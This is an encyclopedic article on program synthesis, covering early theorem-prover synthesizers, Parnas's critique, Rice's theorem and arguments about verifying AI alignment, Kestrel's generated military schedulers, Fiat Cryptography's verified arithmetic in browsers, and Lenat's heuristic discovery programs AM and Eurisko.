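# Generating programs from specifications and heuristics instead of writing them by hand

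## What it means to generate a program instead of writing it

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a person's description of what the program should do, roughly how it should work, or which rules of thumb it should follow. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1950s, first with circuits and formal logic, later with search procedures, and recently with language models, which are neural networks that produce text, including code. AI systems are large pieces of software, so a good synthesizer could take over some of the coding that people do to build them. It could also produce self-written code, meaning generated code that becomes part of the system that generated it or of that system's successor. People have long asked whether they can check such code as well as they check a colleague's, and the question has become more urgent.

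Armando Solar-Lezama's MIT lecture notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), define program synthesis as techniques that generate a program from materials setting "semantic and syntactic requirements" for it. Semantic requirements concern what the program does, while syntactic requirements concern which programs count as candidates.

A compiler, the tool that translates a programming language into machine instructions, also starts from a high-level description. IBM advertised its first FORTRAN compiler in the same terms in the 1950s, as an "Automatic Coding System" that would let the computer code problems for itself. Solar-Lezama distinguishes synthesizers from compilers by their use of search. A compiler applies fixed transformation rules on a fixed schedule to an algorithm that a person has already chosen, while a synthesizer searches a space of possible programs for one that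 meets the requirements, so it has to discover how to do the task. The distinction isn't sharp, since some compilers search among many arrangements of the same code for the fastest. Machine learning also finds a function that fits a description (the data), but it looks within a tightly fixed family, such as linear classifiers or neural networks of a given shape, while synthesis aims at general programs with loops and recursion.

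### What people hand to the machine

A programmer who writes a sorting routine has to decide which numbers to compare, in what order, and where to move them. A person using a synthesizer only has to state what a correct result looks like. A statement of what a program must do is called a specification, and it can be formal (written in logic) or informal (written in prose). *Search-based Program Synthesis*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, specifies sorting with two conditions. Given a list A of n numbers, the output B must contain exactly the same numbers as A (it must be a permutation of A), and B[i] ≤ B[i+1] must hold for every i from 1 to n−1.

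The permutation clause, which requires the output to have the same elements as the input, is easy to forget because in ordinary speech "sorted" refers only to order. Without it, a program that returns an empty list for every input meets the specification, since an empty list contains no neighbouring pair in the wrong order. A synthesizer that tries short programs first would find this program almost at once. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969), an early work on generating programs by machine, has an axiom for "sorted" that explicitly and correctly accepts the empty list, and it relies on a separate clause to require the same elements.

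A formal specification is faithful if it requires everything its author intended and nothing else. Even a specification with only two clauses can fail to do this. Green's version of the permutation clause requires that every number on one list also be on the other, and he restricts the problem to lists without repeated numbers. Without that restriction, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would satisfy the specification.

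Formal specifications are one of several kinds of input for generating a program. These inputs range roughly from those that specify the program's behaviour precisely to those from which the generator must infer it.

- **A formal specification** fixes the right answer for every input and leaves the method open.
- **An algorithm outline with gaps** fixes part of the method too. A programmer might write the loops of a sorting routine and leave the comparisons blank for a solver, which can learn from each counterexample, an input on which its last attempt violated the specification. The outline can also be just a list of permitted building blocks, and the choice of blocks matters. *Search-based Program Synthesis* gives the case of the larger of two integers: no sum of multiples of x and y computes it, but once the grammar allows "if … then … else", a short solution exists. What the outline leaves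 open, some specification or set of tests must still settle.
- **Examples** fix the behaviour at a few points. Excel's FlashFill feature can take "Nancy FreeHafer" and "FreeHafer, N." and infer a small program that reformats the rest of the column. For sorting, the single example 3, 1, 2 → 1, 2, 3 fits a real sort, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3, and a program that moves the first number to the end.
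- **Heuristics**, rules of thumb that guide a search or decision without guaranteeing the best result, suggest moves. "Swap neighbours that are out of order" is a good hint for sorting, but it leaves unsaid what counts as finished.
- **A score to maximise** comes from an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and returns a number. If the evaluator deducts a point for each neighbouring pair out of order, the empty-list program is back, with a perfect score.
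- **Prose** leaves the most open. "Sort these" does not settle whether the order is ascending, whether 10 comes before 9 as it would alphabetically, or whether repeats stay. A language model will usually choose what the person meant, but the request contains nothing against which anyone could prove it.

### From Church's problem to Parnas's objection

The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in 1957. He asked for a method that takes a requirement in a suitable logic and either finds a circuit that satisfies it or determines that none exists. In the notation of *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025), the task is to find an operator F such that Ψ(X, F(X)) holds for every input stream X, where Ψ is the requirement and each output of F depends only on the inputs so far. Büchi and Landweber proved in 1969 that an algorithm can solve this problem. They treated it as an infinite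 game in which one player supplies inputs and the other supplies outputs, so a winning strategy for the second player is the circuit. After their result, the field narrowed to finite-state machines, though Church's own wording was broader. The first synthesizers for ordinary programs date from the same year. Green, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and Waldinger and Lee (1969), in *PROW*, both used a theorem prover to prove that for every input there exists an output meeting the specification. They then read the program off the proof, since a constructive proof has to build the output it says exists. Waldinger and Lee said that their programs were free of logical errors and needed no debugging, which is true only relative to the specification. Green's prover, QA3, wrote a program to sort two numbers, but it could not write one to sort lists in a reasonable time until he reformulated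 the problem with different axioms. An early proposal, SRI's *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, called the first synthesizers "unimpressive" beside a human programmer, but credited them with at least defining the task.

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, David Parnas (1985) argued that "automatic programming" had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". He submitted the essay when he resigned in June 1985 from a panel on computing for the United States' planned missile defence. He traced the term to a paper of the 1940s, where it meant a machine that punched the right holes in paper tape when the programmer typed a short code. Later it meant compilers for FORTRAN and ALGOL. Parnas reasoned that writing a specification is programming if the specification describes an algorithm. If it does not, he expected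 the resulting program to be hopelessly slow. He added that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in algorithms. That objection still holds, but the one about speed is now weaker. Solar-Lezama's list of what synthesizers had produced by 2018 includes Karatsuba's method for multiplying large integers and Strassen's for multiplying matrices, both valued for their speed. Even if generating a program only means using a higher-level language, that language is still useful if two clauses about sorted lists are easier to get right than a sorting routine.

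### Testing, proof and the trusted base

Green explained how writing a program relates to checking one. Let R(x, y) mean that y is a sorted version of x. Checking one result means asking whether R(a, b) holds for two particular lists a and b. Verification means asking whether R(x, g(x)) holds for all x, where g is a program somebody has written. Synthesis means asking whether for every x there is a y such that R(x, y) holds, and requiring the answer to be a program. All three use the same R, which Green observed is often much easier to construct than the program.

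Testing means answering the first of these questions repeatedly, by running the program on some inputs and checking each result. It takes little effort and works on code that nobody understands, but it covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. There are 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, different lists of just ten 32-bit numbers. Verification means proving that the program meets its specification on every allowed input.

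Such a proof breaks into proof obligations, statements that must each be proved before the program counts as verified. Consider a sort that takes numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those before it. The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time round the loop. For this sort, the invariant is that the first k numbers are in ascending order and the whole list is a permutation of the input. The first obligation is that the invariant holds when k is 0. The second is that if it holds for k, inserting the next number makes it hold for k + 1. The third is that when k reaches the length of the list, the invariant implies the specification. A separate argument has to show that the loop ends. None of this is hard for sorting, but for a large program, finding the invariants can take much more thought than writing the loops.

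Parnas doubted proofs as well as specifications. He wrote that proofs tend to be reliable when they are small, polished and carefully read, and unreliable when they are large and only their author has read them. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq address much of that worry. These programs check each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, so a proof of a million steps takes no more human effort to check than a proof of ten. A person or another program still has to come up with the proof.

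Verification still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the result to hold. It includes the specification and the proof checker, and usually also the mathematical description of the programming language, the compiler and the hardware. The specification is the most problematic part. Parnas pointed out that nobody could prove that a program meeting its formal specification would do what people expected, because the specification might be wrong or incomplete. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be sorted, a proof assistant will accept a valid proof that a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A single test with 3, 1, 2 would expose the problem, so it is worth testing programs even after proving them correct.

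### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that seems to make all this hopeless. No procedure can decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Being a correct sorting program is such a property. To see why no procedure can decide it, take any program T and build a new one that first runs T, discards the result, and then sorts its input correctly. The new program sorts if and only if T stops. A procedure that could decide whether any given program sorts correctly could therefore also decide whether any given program stops. This is Turing's halting problem, which no procedure can solve.

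Alfonseca and colleagues have argued from this that ensuring the safety of a superintelligent system is mathematically impossible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a rebuttal from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that the theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement. *Design, Implement and Verify*, a post on LessWrong, adds that the same argument would rule out writing any useful software. Programmers avoid this problem by developing a program together with an understanding of why it works.

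A program generator is in an even better position than a verifier because it chooses which programs to consider. It can propose a candidate, look for a proof, and discard the candidate if it finds none. Or it can work by refinement, making a specification more concrete step by step while preserving its meaning, so that it builds the proof along with the program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the second idea to whole AI systems. They argue that whether an arbitrary model meets an alignment condition is undecidable, but that one can build infinitely many systems that provably meet it from a finite set of proven operations. A generator built either way will reject or never reach some correct programs, but that is acceptable to someone who needs only one sorting routine.

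*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is more pessimistic. It proves that no method of checking that a highly expressive AGI behaves safely can be infallible, complete (able to settle every case) and tractable (fast enough to use) all at once. It also considers whether a safety property survives when a system modifies itself. The fact that real computers are finite does not remove the difficulty, because a related result, Trakhtenbrot's theorem, applies to a certifier that has to cover all finite hardware configurations. A program generator can avoid the three-way limit by giving up completeness. If it may report that it found no proof and try something else, it can still be infallible and tractable, provided it also limits how long it searches. Computability theory does not settle whether such a generator can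 reach enough of the useful programs.

The opposite worry is harder to dismiss, though no theorem supports it. A generator can be limited to provable programs, but only if its designers build in that limit. If they optimise it for passing tests, speed or a benchmark score, a program with a simple proof ranks no higher than a tangled one with the same score. *Design, Implement and Verify* concludes that there is no point in producing an opaque program by brute optimisation and working out afterwards how to verify it. A commenter under the post disagreed, arguing that a verifier that sometimes answers "I don't know" is good enough if it does so only on contrived programs, and that even a large neural network has structure a verifier can use. They disagree about how often the verifier would give up on the code that generators really produce, which can be settled only by examining actual cases.

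The cases can be compared by asking what people supplied, what the machine produced, how anyone checked the result, and what hand work remained. Green's list-sorting program shows why the last question matters. The machine produced a single line of LISP, which sorts the rest of the list and then merges the first element into it, and the proof served as the check. But Green had divided the problem into merging and sorting and written the specification of each. In his first formulation, he had also given the prover the name of the function, the number of its arguments, and the assumption that it already worked on the rest of the list. When that attempt failed, Green himself found a better set of axioms.

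## Kestrel Institute: schedulers derived from formal specifications

Green's theorem prover had no built-in knowledge of programming methods. Green later worked at Kestrel Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto, California, where Douglas Smith and others built knowledge of algorithms into a tool called the Kestrel Interactive Development System (KIDS). KIDS contained formal descriptions of classes of algorithms, and developers picked a class from a menu. In *Toward Practical Applications of Software Synthesis*, Smith and Green counted more than 70 algorithms that people had derived with KIDS, for uses ranging from pattern matching to computational geometry. The best-documented case is military transport scheduling, which involves deciding which aircraft or ship should carry which cargo, and when.

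### How KIDS worked

A developer using KIDS began with a domain theory, a formal account of a subject that defines its concepts and states laws about them. A typical law in scheduling is that if a schedule uses only available aircraft, adding a trip on an available aircraft produces a schedule that still uses only available aircraft. Such laws let the system replace a check of the whole schedule with a check of the latest change. The developer then wrote the specification in the vocabulary of the domain theory and chose an algorithm theory.

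An algorithm theory names the operations that every algorithm of some class needs and states the axioms they must satisfy. Divide-and-conquer needs one operation to break up a problem and another to combine the solutions of the parts. Quicksort and mergesort fill in these operations differently. To fit the theory to a new problem, the developer might choose a standard way of breaking up the input from a library, and KIDS would then look for the matching way of combining. It took the axiom that links the two operations, replaced the unknown one with "there exists a result such that …", and tried to prove the resulting statement from the domain theory. The proof showed what the missing operation had to do. KIDS was applying Green's 1969 method to one missing operation instead of an entire program.

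The developer then refined the program by pointing at an expression and choosing a transformation, such as simplifying it or updating a stored value instead of recomputing it. KIDS carried out most of these transformations within seconds. Finally, the developer selected concrete data structures, and KIDS compiled the result to Lisp.

### Deriving a transport scheduler

*Synthesis of High-Performance Transportation Schedulers* (Smith, Parra and Westfold, 1995) contains a full derivation of a scheduler whose inputs are a list of vehicles and a list of movement requirements. A typical requirement is to fly two tons of bulk cargo from Georgia to Italy, where the cargo is available at time zero and due 86,400 seconds (one day) later.

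The specification asks for a schedule that meets eleven conditions. Everything on a trip must share its origin and its destination, which makes two. A trip must not start before its cargo is available, arrive before the earliest arrival date, or arrive after the due date. Trips by the same vehicle must leave time for the return journey. Passengers and cargo must each fit within the vehicle's capacity, and the vehicle must be of a type that can carry the cargo. Only listed vehicles may appear in the schedule, and every movement must appear in it. The developer writes each condition as a formula. The one on due dates requires, for every movement m on every trip t, that

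start(t) ≤ due(m) − duration(t).

None of this describes how to find a schedule. The problem is NP-complete, so no method known at the time was fast on every large case.

Smith and colleagues first changed how the domain theory represents a schedule. They replaced a set of reservations, each with a movement, a vehicle and a time, with a list of trips for each vehicle in order of time. The condition on return journeys then only has to compare neighbouring trips, rather than every pair of movements on the same vehicle. For a problem with over 15,000 movements, a straightforward formulation would have about 120 million constraints, and one that uses the order of time has about 109,000.

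They then chose global search, an algorithm theory for programs that work on sets of candidate solutions. Here a partial schedule stands for all the complete schedules that extend it. The search starts with an empty schedule, takes the next movement, and tries it on each existing trip and on a new trip for each vehicle. Each choice produces a new partial schedule, so the possibilities form a tree.

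Most branches of this tree lead nowhere. An ideal test would determine whether any feasible schedule s extends the partial schedule p, but computing that would amount to solving the whole problem. KIDS instead derived a cheaper test Φ that every promising partial schedule must pass:

∃s (s extends p ∧ feasible(s)) ⇒ Φ(p).

If Φ(p) is false, no completion of p can work, so the program can safely abandon p. Seven of the eleven conditions yielded such tests. After simplification, the test for origins only compares the port of the new cargo with the port of the trip.

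Much of the speed came from constraint propagation, which means working out what each decision implies for the others. Each trip has a window between its earliest start time (est) and its latest start time (lst). When the program adds cargo to a trip, it updates the windows of that vehicle's trips by two rules:

- est(i) becomes the largest of est(i), est(i−1) plus the round-trip time of trip i−1, and the latest time at which any cargo on trip i becomes available.
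- lst(i) becomes the smallest of lst(i), lst(i+1) minus the round-trip time of trip i, and the earliest due date of any cargo on trip i minus the travel time.

Suppose an aircraft has two trips, each taking ten hours out and ten hours back. Trip 1 can start between hours 0 and 30, and trip 2 between hours 20 and 50. The scheduler adds cargo to trip 1 that becomes available at hour 15. Trip 1 now cannot start before then, so trip 2 cannot start before hour 35. Next the scheduler tries to add cargo to trip 2 that is due at hour 42 and so must leave by hour 32. Trip 2 cannot leave that early, so the program rejects the option at once. Without propagation, the program would still have allowed trip 2 to start at hour 20, and it might have found the conflict only after thousands of further choices.

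KIDS could generate this code because each constraint limits a window by a function of other windows, and the limit only gets tighter as those windows shrink. A fixed-point theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski then guarantees that repeating the rules until nothing changes gives the widest windows the constraints allow, so no valid schedule is lost. KIDS also worked out in advance which windows a given change could affect and generated calls only for those.

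The printed derivation has 15 steps after the initial set-up. One command applied global search with constraint propagation, and a housekeeping step followed. Eight steps simplified expressions, three gave names to repeated expressions so that the program would compute them once, and two compiled the result.

### What the speed comparisons show

The group called this family of programs the Kestrel Transportation Scheduler (KTS). Smith and Parra reported in *Transformational Approach to Transportation Scheduling* that KTS scheduled 15,460 movements in 71 seconds of processor time for a plan to evacuate civilians from a Pacific island. Later versions took 290 seconds on one Sun workstation and 160 on a newer one to schedule a revised form of the same case. The group had been adding detail to the specification, which probably explains much of the slowdown.

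In *Synthesis of Planning and Scheduling Software*, Smith, Parra and Westfold compared KTS with software that the US military was using. They reported that KTS took one to three minutes on a typical problem with 10,000 movements, while JFAST, a tool that estimates whether a plan is feasible, took 2.5 hours, and the schedulers FLOGEN and ADANS took 36 hours. But Kestrel had no direct access to JFAST or FLOGEN and took their times from a 1991 RAND review and a retired military planner. The programs also ran on different machines, and KTS handled more constraints than JFAST but fewer than ADANS. The exact ratios are therefore unreliable, but the gap is so large that KTS was very likely much faster.

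Kestrel's own earlier attempt is a better baseline. In 1991 the group built a scheduler from general-purpose parts, including a standard database manager and optimisation routine. On a small problem with 403 movement records, the first version ran overnight without finding a solution, and the second produced an incomplete schedule after several minutes. KTS solved the problem in 0.4 seconds. Because the same people worked on the same problem, this is good evidence that code specialised to a problem can be far faster than general code.

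These papers don't show that a machine writes better specialised code than a person does, because they don't compare KTS with a complete handwritten scheduler that uses the same algorithm. The closest comparison is a remark by Smith and colleagues that the generated propagation code was "nearly as fast" as handwritten code for the same problem. So the speed came from the algorithm and representation that people chose. With KIDS, it took less work to produce specialised code and to change it. When a constraint changed, the developers edited the theory and generated the program again, which took about 90 minutes for their most complex specification.

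### The Pacific airlift scheduler and Planware

In 1994, Kestrel and the company BBN began building a scheduler for the US Pacific Air Force in Hawaii, which planned flights for 26 C-130 cargo aircraft. Planners there worked largely by hand. After Hurricane Iniki struck Kauai in 1992, they spent hours sketching the relief flights on two sheets of legal paper. The new program, the In-Theater Airlift Scheduler (ITAS), ran on an Apple laptop and scheduled the same relief effort in a few seconds. The Air Force received the first version in August 1994. ITAS was the only scheduler used at an international exercise in September 1995. Kestrel described it as ready for real contingencies, but Kestrel's papers do not report its use in one.

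In *ITAS*, Burstein and Smith listed 23 constraints on aircraft, air crews, ground crews and parking spaces. One limits the length of a crew's working day, and another requires 12 hours' rest afterwards. Realistic problems with about ten aircraft and 50 flights took 5 to 30 seconds. The propagation code was many times more complicated than in KTS, and they thought it would have been quite difficult to write by hand.

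People still did much of the work. The developers wrote a domain theory of about 3,500 lines, from which KIDS generated a shorter program of about 3,000 lines in REFINE, a high-level language, and then about 5,200 lines of Lisp. They also designed the data structures by hand and wrote the functions for choosing which aircraft or crew to try first. For efficiency, they built several constraints into the search structure instead of stating them in the specification. That comes close to Parnas's point that a specification which describes an algorithm is already a program. BBN wrote the interface and the database. Users dealt with odd-shaped cargo themselves, because ITAS did not solve the packing problem.

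The generated code was "barely readable", with few breaks between functions and many intermediate variables. Checking it meant working from the specification or watching what the program did, and the group did both. Air Force staff used each version, which showed the developers what they had left out, and the developers then extended the theory and generated new code. Smith and Green called this process time-consuming but essential. A derivation could show that the code met the specification, but the developers needed the planners to find out whether the specified schedules could be flown.

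Kestrel's next system, Planware, was designed to reduce the work of writing a domain theory. Blaine, Gilham and colleagues explained in *Planware* that its users did not read or write formal specifications. They chose a type of resource from one menu and task attributes, such as due date or origin, from another. Most scheduling constraints require some quantity to stay below, above or equal to a bound, so Planware could build the formula from the chosen attribute. It then assembled the domain theory, always applied global search, and generated Lisp. A job that had taken weeks or months with KIDS now took minutes, but only for what Blaine and colleagues called "a sharply restricted domain". The first Planware could schedule only one class of resource at a time, such as aircraft or crews, and was not yet ready for deployment.

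With a later version, 890 lines of input produced 88,000 lines of Lisp for an airlift model with crews, fuel and parking limits, according to Smith's slides *Specware Technologies*. Line counts make a generator look more productive than it is, since generated code is often bulky, but the ratio is still very different from that of ITAS. Kestrel's researchers had moved the hand work into Planware itself, where they did it once for all schedulers of that kind.

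### What "correct by construction" rests on

Kestrel called its programs correct by construction, meaning that the derivation is the argument for their correctness. Smith's slides give the conditions for this in Specware, which was the general-purpose successor to KIDS and the system Planware ran on. In Specware, a refinement translates the vocabulary of one specification into that of another, and every axiom of the first must become a theorem of the second. For example, translating an abstract ordering into ≤ on the integers requires proving that x ≤ x always holds and that ≤ satisfies the other axioms of an ordering. If all these theorems can be proved, and the last translation into code preserves the definitions, the program stops on every legal input and satisfies the original specification. Smith listed the code generator, the compiler and the underlying machine as the remaining worries.

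The revised evacuation data included 29 movements that were due before they became available. No schedule could meet the specification, so to give a useful answer KTS postponed the due dates by as little as possible. The group had added this behaviour to one version of KTS by hand, rather than deriving it from the specification, and had no formal account of it.

The derivation printed in 1995 also contains a small discrepancy. Its specification has eleven conditions, but the output condition printed with the generated program has ten. The missing one is the rule against arriving too early, and the printed code doesn't test for it either. The two listings probably come from different versions of the specification. A proof assistant would have exposed the mismatch, because it checks a proof against the exact specification and program. KIDS had no independent check, so its users had to trust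 its transformation rules and the laws in their own domain theory. Kestrel later built a generator for smart-card programs that produced a proof along with the code, and a separate checker accepted or rejected the pair. If the checker is sound, a mistake in the generator cannot go unnoticed.

### Why the approach did not spread

Kestrel's papers suggest several reasons, starting with the effort required. The scheduling theories took months to write and filled 50 to 70 pages, which makes sense for an air force but not for a program needed within a week. Kestrel expected to justify this effort by generating whole families of schedulers from one theory. The group did reuse some work when it turned to maintenance at nuclear power plants, where it found that the rule on backup power sources had the same structure as the rule on aircraft parking. Still, each new subject required months of work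 with its experts before reuse could save any effort.

The second difficulty was that KIDS automated each step but relied on a person to choose the steps and supply laws in a form it could use. Kestrel's plan for a full development environment gave this job to specialists in software design and formal modelling, of whom there were few. Planware removed most of the need for them by fixing the choices in advance, but this limited it to scheduling. Users whose problems fell outside its menus still had to choose the steps themselves. Much later, language models offered another way to address the shortage of experts, by generating code and proofs from a specification that a person writes.

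Customers were also under little pressure to pay for proofs. Smith and Green wrote that formal methods needed "some dramatic success stories", and they chose to sell speed instead of correctness. But a customer who wants speed can get it from a good algorithm, even if someone wrote the code by hand. The method had a better chance where many programs share one well-understood theory and a single mistake has serious consequences.

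### Fiat Cryptography

Cryptographic arithmetic meets both conditions. Web browsers use elliptic curves to set up encrypted connections, which requires multiplying numbers of about 256 bits and taking the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Processors work on 32 or 64 bits at a time, so a program has to split each number into pieces, called limbs, and keep track of carries. Experts used to write this code by hand for each prime and each type of processor. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, by Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, gives an example of the errors that could result. In OpenSSL, a widely used library, the code for a curve called P-256 contained several incorrect comments that a value "doesn't overflow", and the first attempt at a fix was also wrong.

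The group, at MIT, built a generator called Fiat Cryptography. It follows Kestrel's basic plan of deriving specialised code from a general theory, but it does so inside the Coq proof assistant, since renamed Rocq. A person first writes an algorithm for numbers of any length as a short program on lists of digits. For addition, the theorem to prove is

value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b),

where "value" turns a list of digits into the number it represents. The proof is a short induction, because at this stage the digits are ordinary whole numbers that cannot overflow.

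The generator then fills in the prime and the number of limbs and carries out every computation that does not depend on the inputs. For example, it turns the addition of two three-digit numbers from a loop over lists into three plain additions. Next it calculates how large each intermediate result can become and assigns that result enough bits. If two inputs can each be as large as 2³¹, their sum can reach 2³², which is too big for a 32-bit register, so the generator assigns a 64-bit one. The group proved this part of the generator correct once, and the proof covers every program it produces.

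This saves the most work when there are many variants. Erbsen and colleagues pointed out that an earlier project that verified finished code needed 27 times as many annotations for multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 as for 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the algorithm was the same. Fiat Cryptography reuses one proof for both. The group generated code for 80 primes, including the first verified high-performance implementation of P-256.

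The generated code was also the fastest known C code for every operation the group measured. Only assembly code written for particular processors beat it, by a modest margin. MIT News reported that the generated code matched the best handwritten code. The correctness guarantee depends on Coq, the C compiler, and a simple program that prints the result as C all working correctly. The theorem covers only the arithmetic, not the security of encryption schemes built on it. To prevent secrets from leaking through running time, the generator uses only operations that normally take the same time for every input, but this protection depends on the compiler and processor behaving as expected.

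Google adopted the code in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library behind Chrome and Android. Erbsen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about half of all encrypted connections from web browsers used it, reasoning that recent versions of Chrome had about 60% of the market and that 90% of connections used one of the two curves it covered. Later slides by the project, *Fiat Cryptography*, raised the figure to "probably over 95%" and added Go and Rust to the languages in which the project can generate code. BoringSSL's *Fiat-Crypto* entry marks the code as both "Security Critical" and "Shipped". Mozilla's *Performance improvements via formally verified cryptography in Firefox* describes replacing the browser's 32-bit code for the Curve25519 elliptic curve with Fiat's.

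This arithmetic is still needed during the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who works on the Go language, explained in 2025 that its standard library now combines a new quantum-resistant method with the older key exchange on Curve25519 by default. Connections still rely on the old curve as well because the new method might turn out to be breakable.

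## FOO, AM and Eurisko: programs built from taught heuristics

Kestrel's schedulers and Fiat's arithmetic both start from formulas that determine whether an output is right. Much of what people know about a task is less precise. An experienced card player can improve a beginner's play by telling them to avoid taking points, though this advice does not determine any single move. In 1959 John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language Lisp, proposed a program called the "advice taker" that could use such help. It would store its knowledge as sentences in logic and deduce from them what to do. A person could then improve its behaviour by adding a sentence, with little knowledge of its inner workings. McCarthy argued that a program must be able to take instruction before it can learn much from experience.

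### Turning advice into a procedure

Jack Mostow's program FOO, short for First Operational Operationaliser, took advice about the card game Hearts. Each player in turn plays a card, following the suit of the first card if possible. The highest card of that suit wins the trick, and the winner takes all the cards in it, including any hearts, which count as penalty points. FOO could not read English. According to the course notes *Example Learning System*, a person first had to rewrite "avoid taking points" as the Lisp expression

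(avoid (take-points me) (trick)).

No player can carry out that instruction directly, because who takes the points depends on everyone's cards. Mostow called the missing work operationalization. *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*, which describes his later system BAR, defines this as converting advice that refers to data or actions the player doesn't have into a procedure that can run. For example, a player can't directly follow the advice not to lead a suit that some opponent has run out of, because players cannot see each other's hands.

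FOO began by unfolding the expression, which means replacing a term with its definition. It replaced "avoid" with the goal of bringing about a trick during which I do not take points. It then split "trick" into two events. First everyone plays a card, and then the winner takes the cards. Nobody takes points during the first event, so only the second matters. FOO then matched "the winner takes a card" against "I take a point card". Both describe the same event only if I am the winner and the trick contains points, so the goal became not to win a trick with points in it. A player cannot choose who wins, but can choose a card, and a low card is less likely to win. After a few more steps, FOO produced advice a player can follow, which is to play a low card when following suit in a trick that may contain points.

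The early steps preserve meaning, as Kestrel's refinements do, but the step to a low card does not, because a three can win a trick if nobody else has a higher card of that suit. Because the other hands are hidden, no rule for choosing a card could guarantee the original goal. FOO therefore turned one heuristic into another that a player could follow, and only playing games with the new heuristic would show how good it was.

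FOO carried out the transformations, but a person chose which one to apply at each step, much as KIDS users did. BAR made some of these choices by means-ends analysis, comparing the current expression with the desired form and looking for a transformation that reduced the difference. It still worked interactively with a user. Choosing the sequence of transformations amounted to designing the program, because different sequences could turn the same advice into very different procedures.

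### AM

Doug Lenat instead wrote many heuristics at the start and then let the program run. His program AM, the subject of his 1976 Stanford thesis, explored elementary mathematics, starting from notions such as sets and lists. Cordell Green supervised the thesis, which Lenat had begun as a project in automatic programming.

AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots for properties such as the concept's examples, its generalisations and a number called its worth. One slot held a definition, a piece of Lisp that returns "true" for anything the concept covers. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) gives the example of a set of sets, whose definition checks that an object is a set and that every element of it is a set. To generalise this concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places. It would then treat the new code as the definition of a new concept, a list of lists, and look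 for examples of it.

People wrote all of AM's heuristics, 243 by Lenat's count. Some added tasks to an agenda, such as finding examples of a concept, along with reasons that determined each task's priority. AM took the highest-priority task, gathered the heuristics attached to the task's concept or to more general concepts, and ran those whose conditions held. These could fill in slots, define new concepts or add further tasks.

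AM's successor, Eurisko, kept this mechanism, and Lenat (1981) saved a log of it. A heuristic proposed finding examples of perfect squares, with priority 825. The task stalled because Eurisko had no record of squaring any numbers, so another heuristic proposed doing that first, with priority 824. After 200 squarings, Eurisko returned to the original task, now with priority 412, and produced 200 examples.

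The discovery of prime numbers made AM famous. Haase, who had partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko at MIT, described how it happened in *Discovery Systems* (1987). When some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, one of AM's heuristics makes the overlap a new concept. AM found that some factorisations of numbers are pairs but most are not, so it made those pairs a concept. It then examined which numbers factor this way and arrived at the primes. Another heuristic restricts an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. When AM restricted addition to primes, it found that the results were the even numbers, and so proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

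AM had no specification of a prime number or of anything else it was to find. It judged concepts by its heuristics for what is interesting, and a person had to recognise what it had found. Haase's account of an earlier step, from lists to numbers, shows how much that person's interpretation could matter. AM had one test for whether two lists are equal and another for whether they have the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal, and found one by replacing every element with the letter T, so that a list of three items becomes T, T, T. Such lists can stand for the counting numbers, but AM treated them only as a special kind of list, and Lenat named them "Numbers". CANONIZE could not work on the kind of concept it produced, so AM used it only once.

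### Disputes over why AM worked

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as their example of AI research that builds impressive systems without making clear what theory they embody. They found that Lenat's general description of AM did not match the heuristics he had listed. For instance, it was unclear where AM kept the heuristics that suggest new tasks, or how a heuristic's condition could depend on what other heuristics had already tried.

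Lenat admitted some sloppiness and agreed with their wider complaint about how AI researchers report their work. He maintained that he had described the control loop correctly and that the complications were inside the rules. He had often coded several related heuristics as one large block of Lisp, and counted that way, AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big. That answers the question about the control loop, but it makes it harder to tell what people supplied, because a large block of Lisp can contain much handwritten procedure that a one-line English summary leaves out.

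In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown gave the heuristics less of the credit for AM's success. AM made small edits to short pieces of Lisp, and because Lisp is so close to mathematics, the edited code often defined another meaningful mathematical concept. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look much more like a fluke. It also explains why AM became less productive over time. As AM built concepts on other concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a blind edit to half a page of code rarely produces anything useful.

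Lenat had earlier blamed AM's decline on its inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it uncovered. Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, called AM a success but a "methodological failure", because nobody had run follow-up experiments to determine which explanation was right. One such experiment would remove the heuristics and edit the Lisp definitions at random. If useful concepts still turned up at nearly the same rate, Lisp would explain most of AM's success.

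### Eurisko: heuristics that edit heuristics

In Eurisko, each heuristic is a frame like any other concept, so heuristics can edit one another and themselves. Lenat began the project in 1976 and reported terrible early results. Each heuristic had an IF slot and a THEN slot, many of which held more than a page of Lisp, and almost any edit broke the code. Over the next six years he divided these two slots into dozens of narrower ones. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another held a slower test of whether it was, and others specified what to print or which concepts to define. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce usable heuristics.

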